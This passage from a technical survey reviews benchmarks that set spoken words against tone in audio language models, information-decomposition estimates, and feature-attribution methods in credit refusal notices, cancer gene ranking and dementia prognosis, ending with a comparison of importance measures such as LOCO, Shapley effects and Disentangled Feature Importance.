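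A speech recording contains words as well as tone, so a model could convert it to text internally and ignore the rest of the sound. Two recent benchmarks, LISTEN and DEAF, therefore make the words conflict with acoustic cues such as tone, voice and background noise. A third, OMD-Bench, makes a sound clip conflict with a separate written text and a video.

### Neutral, matching and conflicting words

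*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced LISTEN, a set of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In the neutral condition, speakers read sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In the matched condition, words and tone express the same emotion. The mismatched condition uses sarcastic lines from television shows. Each model receives the transcript, the recording or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent for these three inputs, in that order.

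| Model | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.4 / 34.0 / 19.8 | 36.4 / 36.6 / 38.6 | 34.0 / 38.5 / 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 85.4 / 29.3 / 25.3 | 38.7 / 42.4 / 43.1 | 34.6 / 37.4 / 39.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 81.2 / 16.5 / 15.2 | 31.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 31.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 / 25.6 / 24.6 | 36.6 / 30.7 / 38.9 | 33.1 / 35.8 / 38.0 |
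| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6 / 34.9 / 41.7 | 38.8 / 37.6 / 40.2 | 31.8 / 36.9 / 42.6 |
| Always the most common answer | 100 / 16.9 / 16.9 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 26.5 | 39.0 / 39.0 / 39.0 |

The high scores for neutral transcripts mean little, because the correct answer to all of those questions is "neutral". Comparing the recording alone with the recording plus its transcript is more informative. The transcript contains no words that the recording lacks, but adding it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%. This suggests that written neutral words can override an emotional tone. The effect does not occur in all the models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7%. The wording of the questions also changed with the input, from focusing on the voice to focusing on both voice and words, which may explain part of the difference.

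The results for sarcasm are harder to interpret because the correct answer depends on the input. Answers to the transcript are graded against the emotion in the words, and answers to the recording against the emotion in the delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 31.8% to 36.9% is therefore a difference between scores on two different tasks. Always choosing the most common emotion would score 39.0% with the recording, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro with both inputs clearly beat that. When the models heard the sarcastic lines, many of their answers were "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models notice the conflict but cannot identify the exact emotion behind it.

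A further 975 questions use laughter, sighs and other sounds without words. The models answered between 15.7% and 22.7% of these correctly, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 32.6%. The models recognise emotion poorly even without words, so a wrong answer to a sarcastic line may mean that the model relied on the words or that it could not interpret the tone.

### Following the voice or the words

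*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that follow misleading text from other errors. It uses 2,756 clips in which the words may conflict with the speaker's emotion, the background sounds, or the speaker's age and gender. For example, a young boy's voice might talk about being a grandmother. Each model answers an open question about the sound, and a second language model labels the answer "correct" if it fits the sound, "trap" if it fits the misleading text, and "other" if it fits neither.

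The test has three levels. In the first, the spoken words conflict with the sound. In the second, the words and sound agree, but the written prompt describes the sound incorrectly. The third combines both kinds of misleading text.

The acoustic sensitivity score (ASS) compares each clip in which words and sound agree with a clip that has the same words but a conflicting sound. It is the share of pairs whose labels differ. The acoustic robustness score (ARS) combines this with accuracy on the conflicting clips:

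$$\text{ASS} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big[\ell_i^{\text{match}} \neq \ell_i^{\text{conflict}}\big], \qquad \text{ARS} = \frac{2\,\text{Acc}\cdot\text{ASS}}{\text{Acc}+\text{ASS}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the label of the answer. The table shows the results for two types of conflict at the first level, in per cent.

| Model | Emotion: accuracy | Emotion: ASS | Emotion: ARS | Speaker: accuracy | Speaker: ASS | Speaker: ARS |
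|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 89.0 | 11.4 | 54.7 | 41.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 95.4 | 5.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4 | 94.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 35.8 | 1.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 81.1 | 24.8 | 66.4 | 33.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 | 79.3 | 14.7 | 32.8 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 85.4 | 11.2 | 71.1 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
| SALMONN | 9.8 | 89.9 | 17.7 | 72.8 | 27.2 | 39.6 |

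Xiong and colleagues interpret these results as a gap between perception and trust. They take the high sensitivity scores to show that the models detect changes in the sound, and the low accuracy to show that they answer by the text anyway. A model can behave like this. Suppose a call-centre model computes $0.2a + 0.8t$ and reports anger whenever the result is positive. With angry words, changing the voice from angry to calm lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, but the answer is still "angry".

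However, the sensitivity score does not show that this happens, because it compares the labels given to answers ("correct" or "trap") and not the answers themselves. A model that uses only the words answers "happy" to happy words in either voice. That answer is correct for the happy voice and a trap for the sad one, so the label changes every time and the model's sensitivity is 100%. A model that always recognizes the tone changes its answer from "happy" to "sad", but both answers are correct, so the label never changes and the model's sensitivity and robustness are both zero.

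The speaker results follow this pattern. For Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen3-Omni and SALMONN, accuracy and sensitivity add up to exactly 100%. This happens if a model labels every matching clip correctly, because its label then changes only when it gets the conflicting clip wrong. The robustness score is then $2\,\text{Acc}(1-\text{Acc})$, which peaks at an accuracy of 50% and falls above that. SALMONN therefore scores lower than Qwen2-Audio in robustness, at 39.6% against 40.0%, although it answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

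Accuracy and the share of trap answers are more useful. On emotion, all seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions, which suggests that the text misled them systematically. For GPT-4o-Audio, 65% of the answers at the first level matched the words and 34% matched neither the words nor the correct emotion. At the third level, 99.7% matched the text. When the prompt named the correct emotion instead, the same model was right 94% of the time, so its answers followed the prompt whether the emotion it named was right or wrong.

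The models did not always follow the text, and four of the seven identified the speaker correctly in more than half of the first-level conflicts. But a false description in the prompt could override both the voice and the spoken words. On clips where the two agreed, it reduced SALMONN's accuracy from 72.8% to 7.3% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 66.4% to 8.2%.

Some of the clips are also hard for people. Four annotators answered multiple-choice versions of the questions for 100 first-level clips of each type. They were right about the speaker every time, about the background in 75% of votes and about the emotion in only 52%. The synthetic voices may not always convey the intended emotion. This could explain some errors about emotion, but it would not by itself make the answers match the words.

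### Replacing video, audio and text in turn

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) extended the approach to three modalities. Each test item in OMD-Bench starts with a video, a sound clip and a written description of the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replace none, some or all of the three with material about something else, covering all eight combinations. The questions require general knowledge about the original object, and one of the five answer options is to abstain. The table gives average accuracy for ten models on the synthetic half of the benchmark.

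| Inputs that still show the original object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video, audio and text | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Audio and text | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Audio only | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

Replacing the text lowers performance the most, while replacing the audio barely lowers it. Al Nazi and colleagues also calculate Shapley values, using accuracy as the value function. Text has the highest Shapley value in all ten models. In the three models where audio has a positive value, text accounts for 44% to 64% of the total. Audio has a negative value in the other seven, and the researchers call it "actively detrimental" in most models.

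The negative values have a simpler explanation. If all three inputs are replaced, the correct answer is nearly always to abstain, so the 52.6% in the last row mostly measures how often the models abstain. If only the audio is original, the correct answer is nearly always the fact about the original object. For the average accuracies, the Shapley value of audio in percentage points is

$$\tfrac13(36.4 - 52.6) + \tfrac16(70.5 - 68.7) + \tfrac16(83.9 - 79.6) + \tfrac13(90.0 - 89.3) \approx -4.$$

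Only the first term is negative, and it compares success at two different tasks. The three models with positive audio values also did worst when all inputs were replaced. Gemini 2.0 did best in that condition, at 81.8%, and has the most negative audio value, at −24 points. So a model can lower its audio score by learning when to abstain.

Changing the baseline shifts all three Shapley values by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same and text still has the largest value. But the percentage shares do change. For Uni-MoE-2, text's share would fall from 64% to 49% if the baseline accuracy were zero.

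Text does not always dominate, though. When only the text was replaced, the models still answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, so they usually followed the video and audio over the text. When two inputs are replaced, the video, audio and text usually show three different objects, and nothing marks one of them as the original. The answer options probably reveal which one is original, because they often include the correct answer for that object and none for the replacements. Removing the options for two Qwen models lowered their accuracy with two replaced inputs from about 66% to about 6%. Accuracy was then lowest, at 0.8% to 4.3%, when only the text was original, although that had been the easiest of the two-replacement cases with options.

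### From conflicts to ordinary inputs

A conflict shows which input determines the answer when the inputs disagree. The model may combine them differently when they agree. Suppose the call-centre inputs can vary in strength, so that $a$ and $t$ lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a model computes

$$f(a,t) = \begin{cases} (a+t)/2 & \text{if } a \text{ and } t \text{ have the same sign,} \\ t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

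If the voice is angry and the words are calm, or the reverse, this model follows the words, so a conflict test would classify it as text-only, even though the voice has half the weight on ordinary calls. Another model could use only the words on ordinary calls and switch to the voice whenever the two disagree, and the same test would classify it as audio-only. If the training data contain no conflicts, they don't favor any particular rule for handling them.

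Al Nazi and colleagues defend testing with conflicting inputs because, in natural data, one modality often carries more information than another, so a difference in influence may reflect the data and not the model. In their benchmark, by contrast, people recognised the object from video, audio or text alone in 93% to 95% of cases. Each item also serves as its own baseline, so any change in the answer must come from the replaced input. Janzing and colleagues used the same reasoning about interventions to defend marginal attribution. Contradictory inputs also occur in practice, for instance when a doctor's notes disagree with a scan, and Xiong and colleagues give sarcasm as an everyday example.

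The argument establishes that the replaced input caused the change, but not that the same holds when the inputs agree. A language model may also find a sound harder to interpret than a written description, even if people recognise both equally well. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may contain extra cues and that their results may not apply to milder disturbances such as background noise.

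Smaller changes would keep the inputs closer to ordinary use. In the model above, reducing the anger in the voice from 0.8 to 0.6 while the words stay at 0.4 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.5, which shows the voice's influence without making the voice and words openly conflict. This works only if callers' tone and words vary somewhat independently. The more closely they are linked, the smaller the change an experimenter can make before the inputs become unusual again.

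### Information in the data and in the answers

Estimates of redundant, unique and synergistic information could avoid conflicts, but their meaning depends on the outcome $Y$. They describe the data if $Y$ is the caller's true emotion, and how the model's answer relates to the inputs if $Y$ is that answer. Models with identical answers get identical estimates, so researchers have to change the inputs here too.

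Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, did this for three models that answer questions about music videos. They kept the question fixed and replaced each model's internal encoding of the video or the audio with random noise of the same mean and variance. They then decomposed the information that video and audio provide about the model's answer. The results below are for questions that should require both video and audio.

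| Model | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergistic | Redundant | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.003 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Synergy is small even for these questions, and video dominates. Mismatched videos also reduced accuracy more than mismatched audio did. For VITA-1.5, the audio's unique and synergistic information together make up 38% of the total, but removing the audio lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The audio evidently changes many answers without making them much more accurate.

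The near absence of redundancy is surprising, because a violin is usually both visible and audible. The noise used to replace an input may be responsible. If it disturbs the model's answers differently depending on which input it replaces, the two inputs will appear to provide different information. The definition of redundancy is unlikely to be the cause, since the estimator uses the same constraints as BROJA, which tends to give high redundancy.

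The decomposition also depends on the question. In one example, the researchers kept the same video and audio but changed the question from whether the violin was playing the high pitch to which instrument was playing. The synergy in the model's later layers dropped substantially. A single figure for how much a model combines sound and image would not show this difference between questions.

Fang and colleagues also analysed 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks. Some benchmarks mostly produced synergy between image and text, while others mostly produced information unique to the text. Estimated synergy also varied between models on the same benchmark. After identical fine-tuning, it was 1.20 on MMStar for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.00 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.20 for Gemma3-12B. Their accuracies were much closer, at 62%, 60% and 56%. Since the images and questions were the same, the sixfold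 difference in synergy must come from the models or from the estimation.

### Estimates for sentiment in speech

In *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, Ma and Yu (2025) use the true rating as the outcome for sentiment data. They train a separate encoder for each of two modalities and push the encodings and transformed ratings towards a joint normal distribution, which makes the decomposition easier to compute. The clips come from CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, two collections of online opinion videos. The last column shows the correlation between predicted and actual sentiment on test clips.

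| Data and modalities | Unique (first, second) | Redundant | Synergistic | Test correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI, audio and text | 0.103, 0.209 | 9.147 | 0.312 | 0.66 |
| MOSI, video and text | 0.053, 0.058 | 1.375 | 4.228 | 0.66 |
| MOSI, audio and video | 0.023, 0.152 | 9.148 | 0.331 | 0.15 |
| MOSEI, audio and text | 0.021, 0.025 | 0.192 | 0.298 | 0.66 |
| MOSEI, video and text | 0.023, 0.030 | 0.318 | 0.690 | 0.66 |
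| MOSEI, audio and video | 0.012, 0.042 | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.23 |

Ma and Yu describe audio and text as notably redundant, which they connect to intonation often reflecting the emotion in the words. Redundancy is 94% of the total for this pair in MOSI, but 36% in the larger MOSEI, where synergy is higher. Because the two datasets contain similar material, the difference is hard to attribute to speech itself.

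The totals are also too large to measure how well the inputs predict new ratings. For normally distributed variables, a correlation of $r$ between prediction and outcome corresponds to information of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$, or about 0.29 for $r = 0.66$. The MOSI total for audio and text is 9.77, which would require a correlation above 0.999999. In MOSEI, audio with video has almost the same total as audio with text (0.55 and 0.54), although its predictions are far worse. Either overfitting of the encoders to the training clips or numerical problems in the estimate would produce such numbers. In both cases, the totals describe the trained encodings and can't be used to determine how much sentiment information audio and text share.

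### Missing modalities

Missing inputs can also make estimates for the data wrong. Suppose half of all calls come over a clear line, and both tone and words reveal the caller's emotion. On the other half, the line is bad enough to make the words unintelligible, but the tone still reveals the emotion. Across all calls, the audio provides 1 bit about the emotion, and the transcript provides 0.5 bits, all redundant with the audio. The audio therefore has 0.5 bits of unique information.

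Now suppose the software saves a transcript for every clear call but only 10% of the bad ones. If an analyst keeps only calls with both inputs, 91% of the sample is clear calls. The estimated redundancy rises to 0.91 bits, and the unique information in the audio falls to 0.09 bits. The analyst might conclude that the company can stop storing recordings, even though the recordings are the only useful input for half of its calls.

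Counting each bad-line call with a transcript ten times restores the correct proportions. This correction, called inverse probability weighting, requires the analyst to know how the chance of a missing transcript depends on line quality. It also requires at least some transcripts from bad lines, because weighting could not recover their contents if the software had saved none.

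## Feature scores in credit, genomics and medicine

An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why. A cancer researcher may use a model's importance ranking to choose genes for laboratory work, and a doctor may read an explanation of a patient's dementia risk. Studies in all three fields have found that defensible choices of model or attribution method change the explanations these people would receive. None of the studies followed applicants, experiments or patients afterwards, so they can't show how often anyone was harmed.

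### Reasons for refusing credit

The lender's duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which applicants would benefit from knowing, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or already owed too much. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says in its official interpretation that a lender must disclose the principal reasons, and that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

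Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, show how a bank can derive such reasons from a model that predicts default. The bank compares the refused applicant $x^D$ with a reference point $x^A$ that the model would accept, and divides the difference between the model's outputs among the features:

$$f(x^D) - f(x^A) = \sum_k E_k,$$

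where $f$ is the log-odds of default. Each $E_k$ is a Shapley value with $x^A$ as the baseline, the version that Sundararajan and Najmi prefer. The features with the largest positive scores become the reasons.

The Wells Fargo researchers tested this on simulated records of 50,000 customers with ten features. Their neural network rejected applicants with a predicted default risk above 25%. The table shows how the difference from the reference point is divided among features for two rejected applicants, whose predicted risks were 29% and 86%. Balances and credit utilisation make up the small remainder.

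| Feature | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.5% | 26.5% |
| Credit inquiries, last 12 months | 31.2% | 0% |
| Credit card inquiries, last 24 months | 5.7% | 0% |
| Accounts 30 days past due, last 12 months | 0% | 31.3% |
| Accounts 60 days past due, last 6 months | 0% | 16.6% |
| Amount past due | 0% | 28.9% |

The two inquiry counts are strongly correlated, so retraining the model could easily swap their ranks. The first applicant has 3 general inquiries, which add about 0.34 each to the log-odds, and 4 card inquiries, which add about 0.05 each. If a retrained model added 0.05 per general inquiry and 0.26 per card inquiry instead, the combined effect would still be about 1.2, and predictions would hardly change for anyone whose two counts were in similar proportion. But card inquiries would now rank second among the reasons, and general inquiries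 would fall far behind.

Splitting credit among related features can also raise the rank of an unrelated one. The three measures of late payment together account for 77% of the second applicant's difference. If a retrained model divided this equally among them, each would get about 26%, and length of credit history would move from third place to first. The notice would then list first a factor that contributes about a third as much as the three late-payment measures combined.

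Nair and colleagues group correlated features, mainly to avoid artificial rows that mix the applicant's values with the reference point's. For the second applicant, one of these rows has two accounts 60 days late in the past six months but none 30 days late in the past year, which is impossible. Switching all measures of late payment together prevents this row. With features grouped this way, inquiries account for 36% of the first applicant's difference, and late payment for 76% of the second's. The researchers also consider these broader reasons easier to explain to applicants.

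Joint scores still depend on the reference point. The example uses the 75th percentile of every feature, but the researchers also discuss medians and the nearest point that the model would accept. If the reference point had the same inquiry counts as the first applicant, inquiries would score zero and be left out of the notice.

### Whether retraining makes a notice wrong

Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model relies mainly on income after some training runs and mainly on the debt-to-income ratio after others. They call a notice that names income "a coin flip". In their own simulation, however, the two features swapped places only 8% of the time at a correlation of 0.99. In German credit data, the applicant's job and whether the applicant had a telephone swapped places 40% of the time. Neither was among the four features with the highest average importance, so this instability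 would rarely affect a notice.

Their simulation of loan applications is stronger evidence. The top reason for refusal depended on the model for 43% of refused applicants, and the top two reasons were unstable for 72%. However, the most common swap was between salary and bonus, and a notice that gave "income" as the reason would be the same in either case.

One can argue here too that an explanation concerns only the deployed model. The CFPB's wording supports this argument, since a lender has not "considered or scored" anything with a model it never used.

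The same wording creates a problem for Caraker and colleagues' proposed remedy of averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models. If the lender decides with a single model that uses salary, and most of the other models use bonus, the averaged scores could lead the lender to cite bonus as a reason for a refusal that bonus did not affect. The averaged scores would be accurate if the lender also based its decisions on the models' averaged predictions. Conditional attribution has a similar problem because it can assign importance to a feature that the deployed model ignores.

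The reply is less satisfactory for applicants who want to use the reasons to improve their chances. Someone who follows an accurate notice and avoids new credit inquiries for a year may gain little if the lender's retrained model puts more weight on card inquiries over two years.

### Gene lists that depend on a search grid

Researchers who rank genes usually want to learn about a disease, not one trained model, so the rankings of other accurate models matter more. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, measured how much a routine training setting changes these rankings. The models had to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples.

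The models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. Bensmail trained them with 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 random divisions of the patients into training and test sets. Each combination of penalty strength and training set has only one solution, so random seeds had no effect on the models.

Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions and for weakly penalised models in none. *CCK* was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and for weakly penalised models in 87.

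Correlation between genes could produce this pattern. Suppose a linear regression predicts $y = x_1 + 0.5x_3$ from three standardised features, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The feature $x_2$ has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the coefficients are 0.73, 0.23 and 0.45, and at $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.37, 0.28 and 0.25. The stronger penalty moves $x_2$ from last place to second because it spreads weight over correlated features. If all three features were independent, the penalty would shrink their coefficients by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

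Bensmail found some evidence that correlation between genes was the cause. When Bensmail replaced the genes with uncorrelated combinations of them, the explanations no longer separated into groups. But the replacement also discarded much of the data, so the test doesn't prove it.

Researchers often train models over a grid of penalty strengths, average the explanations and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated this with 50 researchers, each of whom averaged the explanations of 100 of the trained models. The table shows the results of shifting the grid without changing its width. It uses the software's setting $C$, which is small when the penalty is strong. The closest model is the one whose top 50 genes overlap most with the reported 50.

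| Centre of the grid ($C$) | $C$ of the closest model | Strong-penalty genes reported (of 11) | Weak-penalty genes reported (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

The choice of grid would also affect which genes researchers spend money studying in the laboratory. Bensmail had each simulated researcher set aside 25 genes that the models had in common and pick the ten highest-ranked of the rest. The lists from grids centred at 0.01 and 10 shared an average of only 2.4 genes, although the average accuracy of their models differed by only 0.06 percentage points. This comparison does not show which list would lead to better results.

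*HMGCS2* appeared in none of the 50 reports from a typical grid between 0.01 and 10. Laboratory studies had found less of its protein in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue, so the averaging removed a gene with some independent support. Accuracy was also a slight reason to keep it, since strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions. They count as equally good only because Bensmail accepts differences of up to one percentage point.

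### When an average matches no model

If explanations formed separate clusters, their average could fall between the clusters and describe none of the models. Bensmail did not find clear clusters in the tumour data. The explanations changed gradually with the penalty, and the number of groups that a clustering algorithm found depended on the attribution method. With the typical grid and LIME scores, the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with one of the averaged models. Still, for 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the list combined the genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any model they had averaged.

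The average was much less representative in a second test. Bensmail reconstructed a published method that uses 22,835 genes to predict whether a tumour will resist radiation, and trained it on 20 random samples of the same 915 tumours. Two of these models typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The averaged list shared at most 23 genes with any one model's list, and none of its genes appeared in all 20 lists.

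The disagreement came from differences between the models, not from the choice of patients used to calculate the scores. When one model was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients, about 47 of its top 50 genes were the same, while two models explained on the same 40 patients shared about ten. But the models had trained on different patients, and their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Part of the disagreement therefore arose because 915 tumours are too few to establish much about so many genes, and more data might reduce it.

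Other training methods can give consistent explanations. On the first dataset, boosted tree models that differed only in their random seed had very similar SHAP scores. Of the 16 genes typical of strongly penalised regressions, 13 each ranked in the top 50 of at least 70% of the boosted models.

### Credit for a missing brain scan

Medical predictions often have to be explained when some of the model's inputs are missing. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies models that predict whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The models use MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid, a genetic marker, cognitive tests and demographic data. Of the 763 eligible participants in the research cohort, 382 had no PET scan.

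For the main experiment, Kamalov took the 307 participants with complete records and hid the first four modalities in all 15 possible combinations. Kamalov then calculated one Shapley value per modality and measured the share of the summed absolute values that fell on hidden modalities. The table compares five ways of handling the missing data, averaged over all 15 patterns. The first reference is an input with every modality at its average, and the second is a sample of real participants.

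| Treatment of missing modalities | Share with average reference | Share with sample reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0% | 17.8% |
| Predict from the other modalities | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fill in the average and flag the gap | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Remove the modality | 19.0% | 13.1% |

The single zero occurs because the filled-in value and the reference value are identical, which makes their difference zero whatever the model does, so it does not count as a success. With the sample reference, all five methods gave credit to data that the model never received, and that data's share of the credit rose to between 28% and 45% when all four modalities were missing. The methods predicted dementia about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference in scores.

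When software predicts a missing value from another feature, there is more than one way to divide the credit between the two features. Suppose a model averages an MRI score and a PET score, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.6. A patient has an MRI score of 1 and no PET scan, so the software fills in a PET score of 0.6 and the model outputs 0.8. Relative to an average patient, MRI is credited with 0.5 and PET with 0.3. But because the software calculated the PET score from the MRI score, it is equally valid to describe the procedure as multiplying the MRI score by 0.8 and give MRI all the credit.

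The last two methods fill in no measurements, so the credit they assign needs another explanation. Plausibly, the models relied more on the remaining modalities when one was missing, and the calculation attributed that shift to the missing one. Kamalov suggests instead that the models may respond to a modality's absence, which can be informative because scans depend on a patient's consent and the study site. This can't explain much of the result here, because the models trained on complete records from which the software deleted modalities at random, so the gaps carried no information about the patient.

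Kamalov also had language models turn the scores into reports for doctors. When the prompt didn't explicitly name the missing modalities, three open-weight models mentioned a missing modality only 48% of the time. When it did, this rose to 88%, and claims that cited missing modalities as evidence fell from 2.1% to 0.1%.

Giving missing modalities a larger share of the credit also made such claims more likely. Kamalov reports that the odds doubled with a one-unit increase in this share, which is the whole range from 0% to 100%. An increase from 12% to 23%, roughly the gap between the best and worst methods, would raise the odds by only about 8%.

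The reports were least reliable about whether a missing test was worth ordering. Restoring a hidden PET scan changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled gaps. Before any checking, the open-weight models' statements about whether a missing test would make such a difference were right only 27% to 41% of the time, depending on the prompt. Some reports argued that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its importance score was small, but a small importance score doesn't show how much a real result would change the output. In the example above, the missing scan was credited with 0.3, yet a real PET score of 2 would raise the output from 0.8 to 1.5, and a score of −1 would lower it to 0.

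Checking the statements against the restored data and asking for revisions raised their accuracy to 69%. A clinic would not yet have the real results, so it could do this only with hypothetical ones. The experiment also judged each statement by the model's response, not by the patient's health, and no one's treatment depended on the reports.

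## Importance measures that answer different questions

The value of ordering a PET scan depends on what it would add to the information a doctor already has. The scan's share of a model's output does not measure this. Statisticians call the quantity that a measure is meant to estimate its estimand, and the right estimand depends on the decision being made.

Suppose a clinic can measure a hormone with two blood tests. The first gives the exact level, so $Y = X_1$. The second is cheaper and has a correlation of 0.99 with the first. Both results follow a standard normal distribution, and the clinic's model is $f(x) = x_1$. The table shows five measures of global importance, scaled so that 1 equals the total variance of the hormone level.

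| Measure | First test | Second test | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 1 | 0.980 | accuracy of a prediction from this test only |
| LOCO | 0.020 | 0 | accuracy lost by dropping the test and refitting the model |
| Shapley effect | 0.510 | 0.490 | share of the explained variance, averaged over orders of arrival |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | rise in this model's error if it receives other patients' values |
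| Conditional permutation importance | 0.040 | 0 | the same, if those patients match on the other test |

### Matching the measure to the decision

A clinic that has neither test and can afford only one needs the first row. The cheap test alone explains $0.99^2$, or 98%, of the variance, which may be good enough.

A clinic that already runs both tests and wants to save money needs LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), which compares the full model with one refitted without the feature. Without the exact test, the best prediction is $0.99x_2$, whose mean squared error is $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.020$. The clinic could therefore drop the expensive test with little loss of accuracy. However, LOCO scores apply to one removal at a time. The two scores add up to 0.020, but dropping both tests would raise the error to the outcome's entire variance, so an analyst who uses LOCO for feature selection has to recompute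 it after each removal.

Shapley effects apply the Shapley value to the variance that each set of features explains. The exact test adds 1 to the explained variance if it is added before the other test and 0.020 if it is added after, so its score is the average, 0.510. The scores add up to the total explained variance, which makes them useful for dividing that total among the features. They are less useful for deciding which tests to buy, because the exact test would add either 1 or 0.020, depending on whether the clinic already has the other test.

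Permutation importance describes the model in use. An auditor needs it to find out which inputs the model relies on, or how badly the model would fail if the laboratory mixed up its samples. The score is 2 because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2. This is twice the error of predicting the average for everyone, because using another patient's result causes larger errors than a missing result would.

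Conditional permutation importance takes the replacement from a patient with the same result on the other test. Among such patients, the exact result varies with a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the error rises by 0.040. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that under squared error this is the same quantity as LOCO on a different scale. If the model equals the true regression function $\mu(x) = \mathbb E[Y \mid X = x]$, LOCO and half the conditional permutation importance are both equal to

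$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ contains all features except $j$. Some authors include the factor of ½ in the definition and others do not, so the gap between 0.020 and 0.040 is a matter of convention. With other loss functions the two measures may differ.

Strong dependence also makes it harder to put a reliable margin of error on LOCO scores. It pushes the scores towards zero, even for a test as informative as the exact one, and the usual confidence intervals are not valid near zero. Du and colleagues describe constructing intervals that remain valid there as an unsolved problem. Analysts can widen the intervals, but they will then miss some real effects.

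### Disentangled Feature Importance

LOCO treats shared information as redundant, which is appropriate for choosing features. Du and colleagues instead want to describe how predictive signal is spread over the measurements a model receives. Someone monitoring those measurements for faults might wrongly ignore the exact hormone test because its LOCO score is 0.020. Du and colleagues' measure, Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), credits a feature for signal even if other features carry it too.

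DFI first transforms the features into independent ones, called latent features. Many transformations can do this. The default is optimal transport, which moves the standardised data as little as possible. For the two tests, leaving aside a small amount of randomness that the software adds, it gives

$$X_1 = 0.755\,Z_1 + 0.655\,Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.655\,Z_1 + 0.755\,Z_2,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and standard normal. The next step computes the importance of each latent feature, which LOCO can do without distortion because the latent features share no information. Since $Y = X_1$, these scores are the squared coefficients in the first equation, 0.571 and 0.429. The last step passes them back to the tests in proportion to the squared sensitivity of each test to each latent feature:

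$$\phi_1 = 0.571 \cdot 0.571 + 0.429 \cdot 0.429 = 0.510,$$

$$\phi_2 = 0.429 \cdot 0.571 + 0.571 \cdot 0.429 = 0.490.$$

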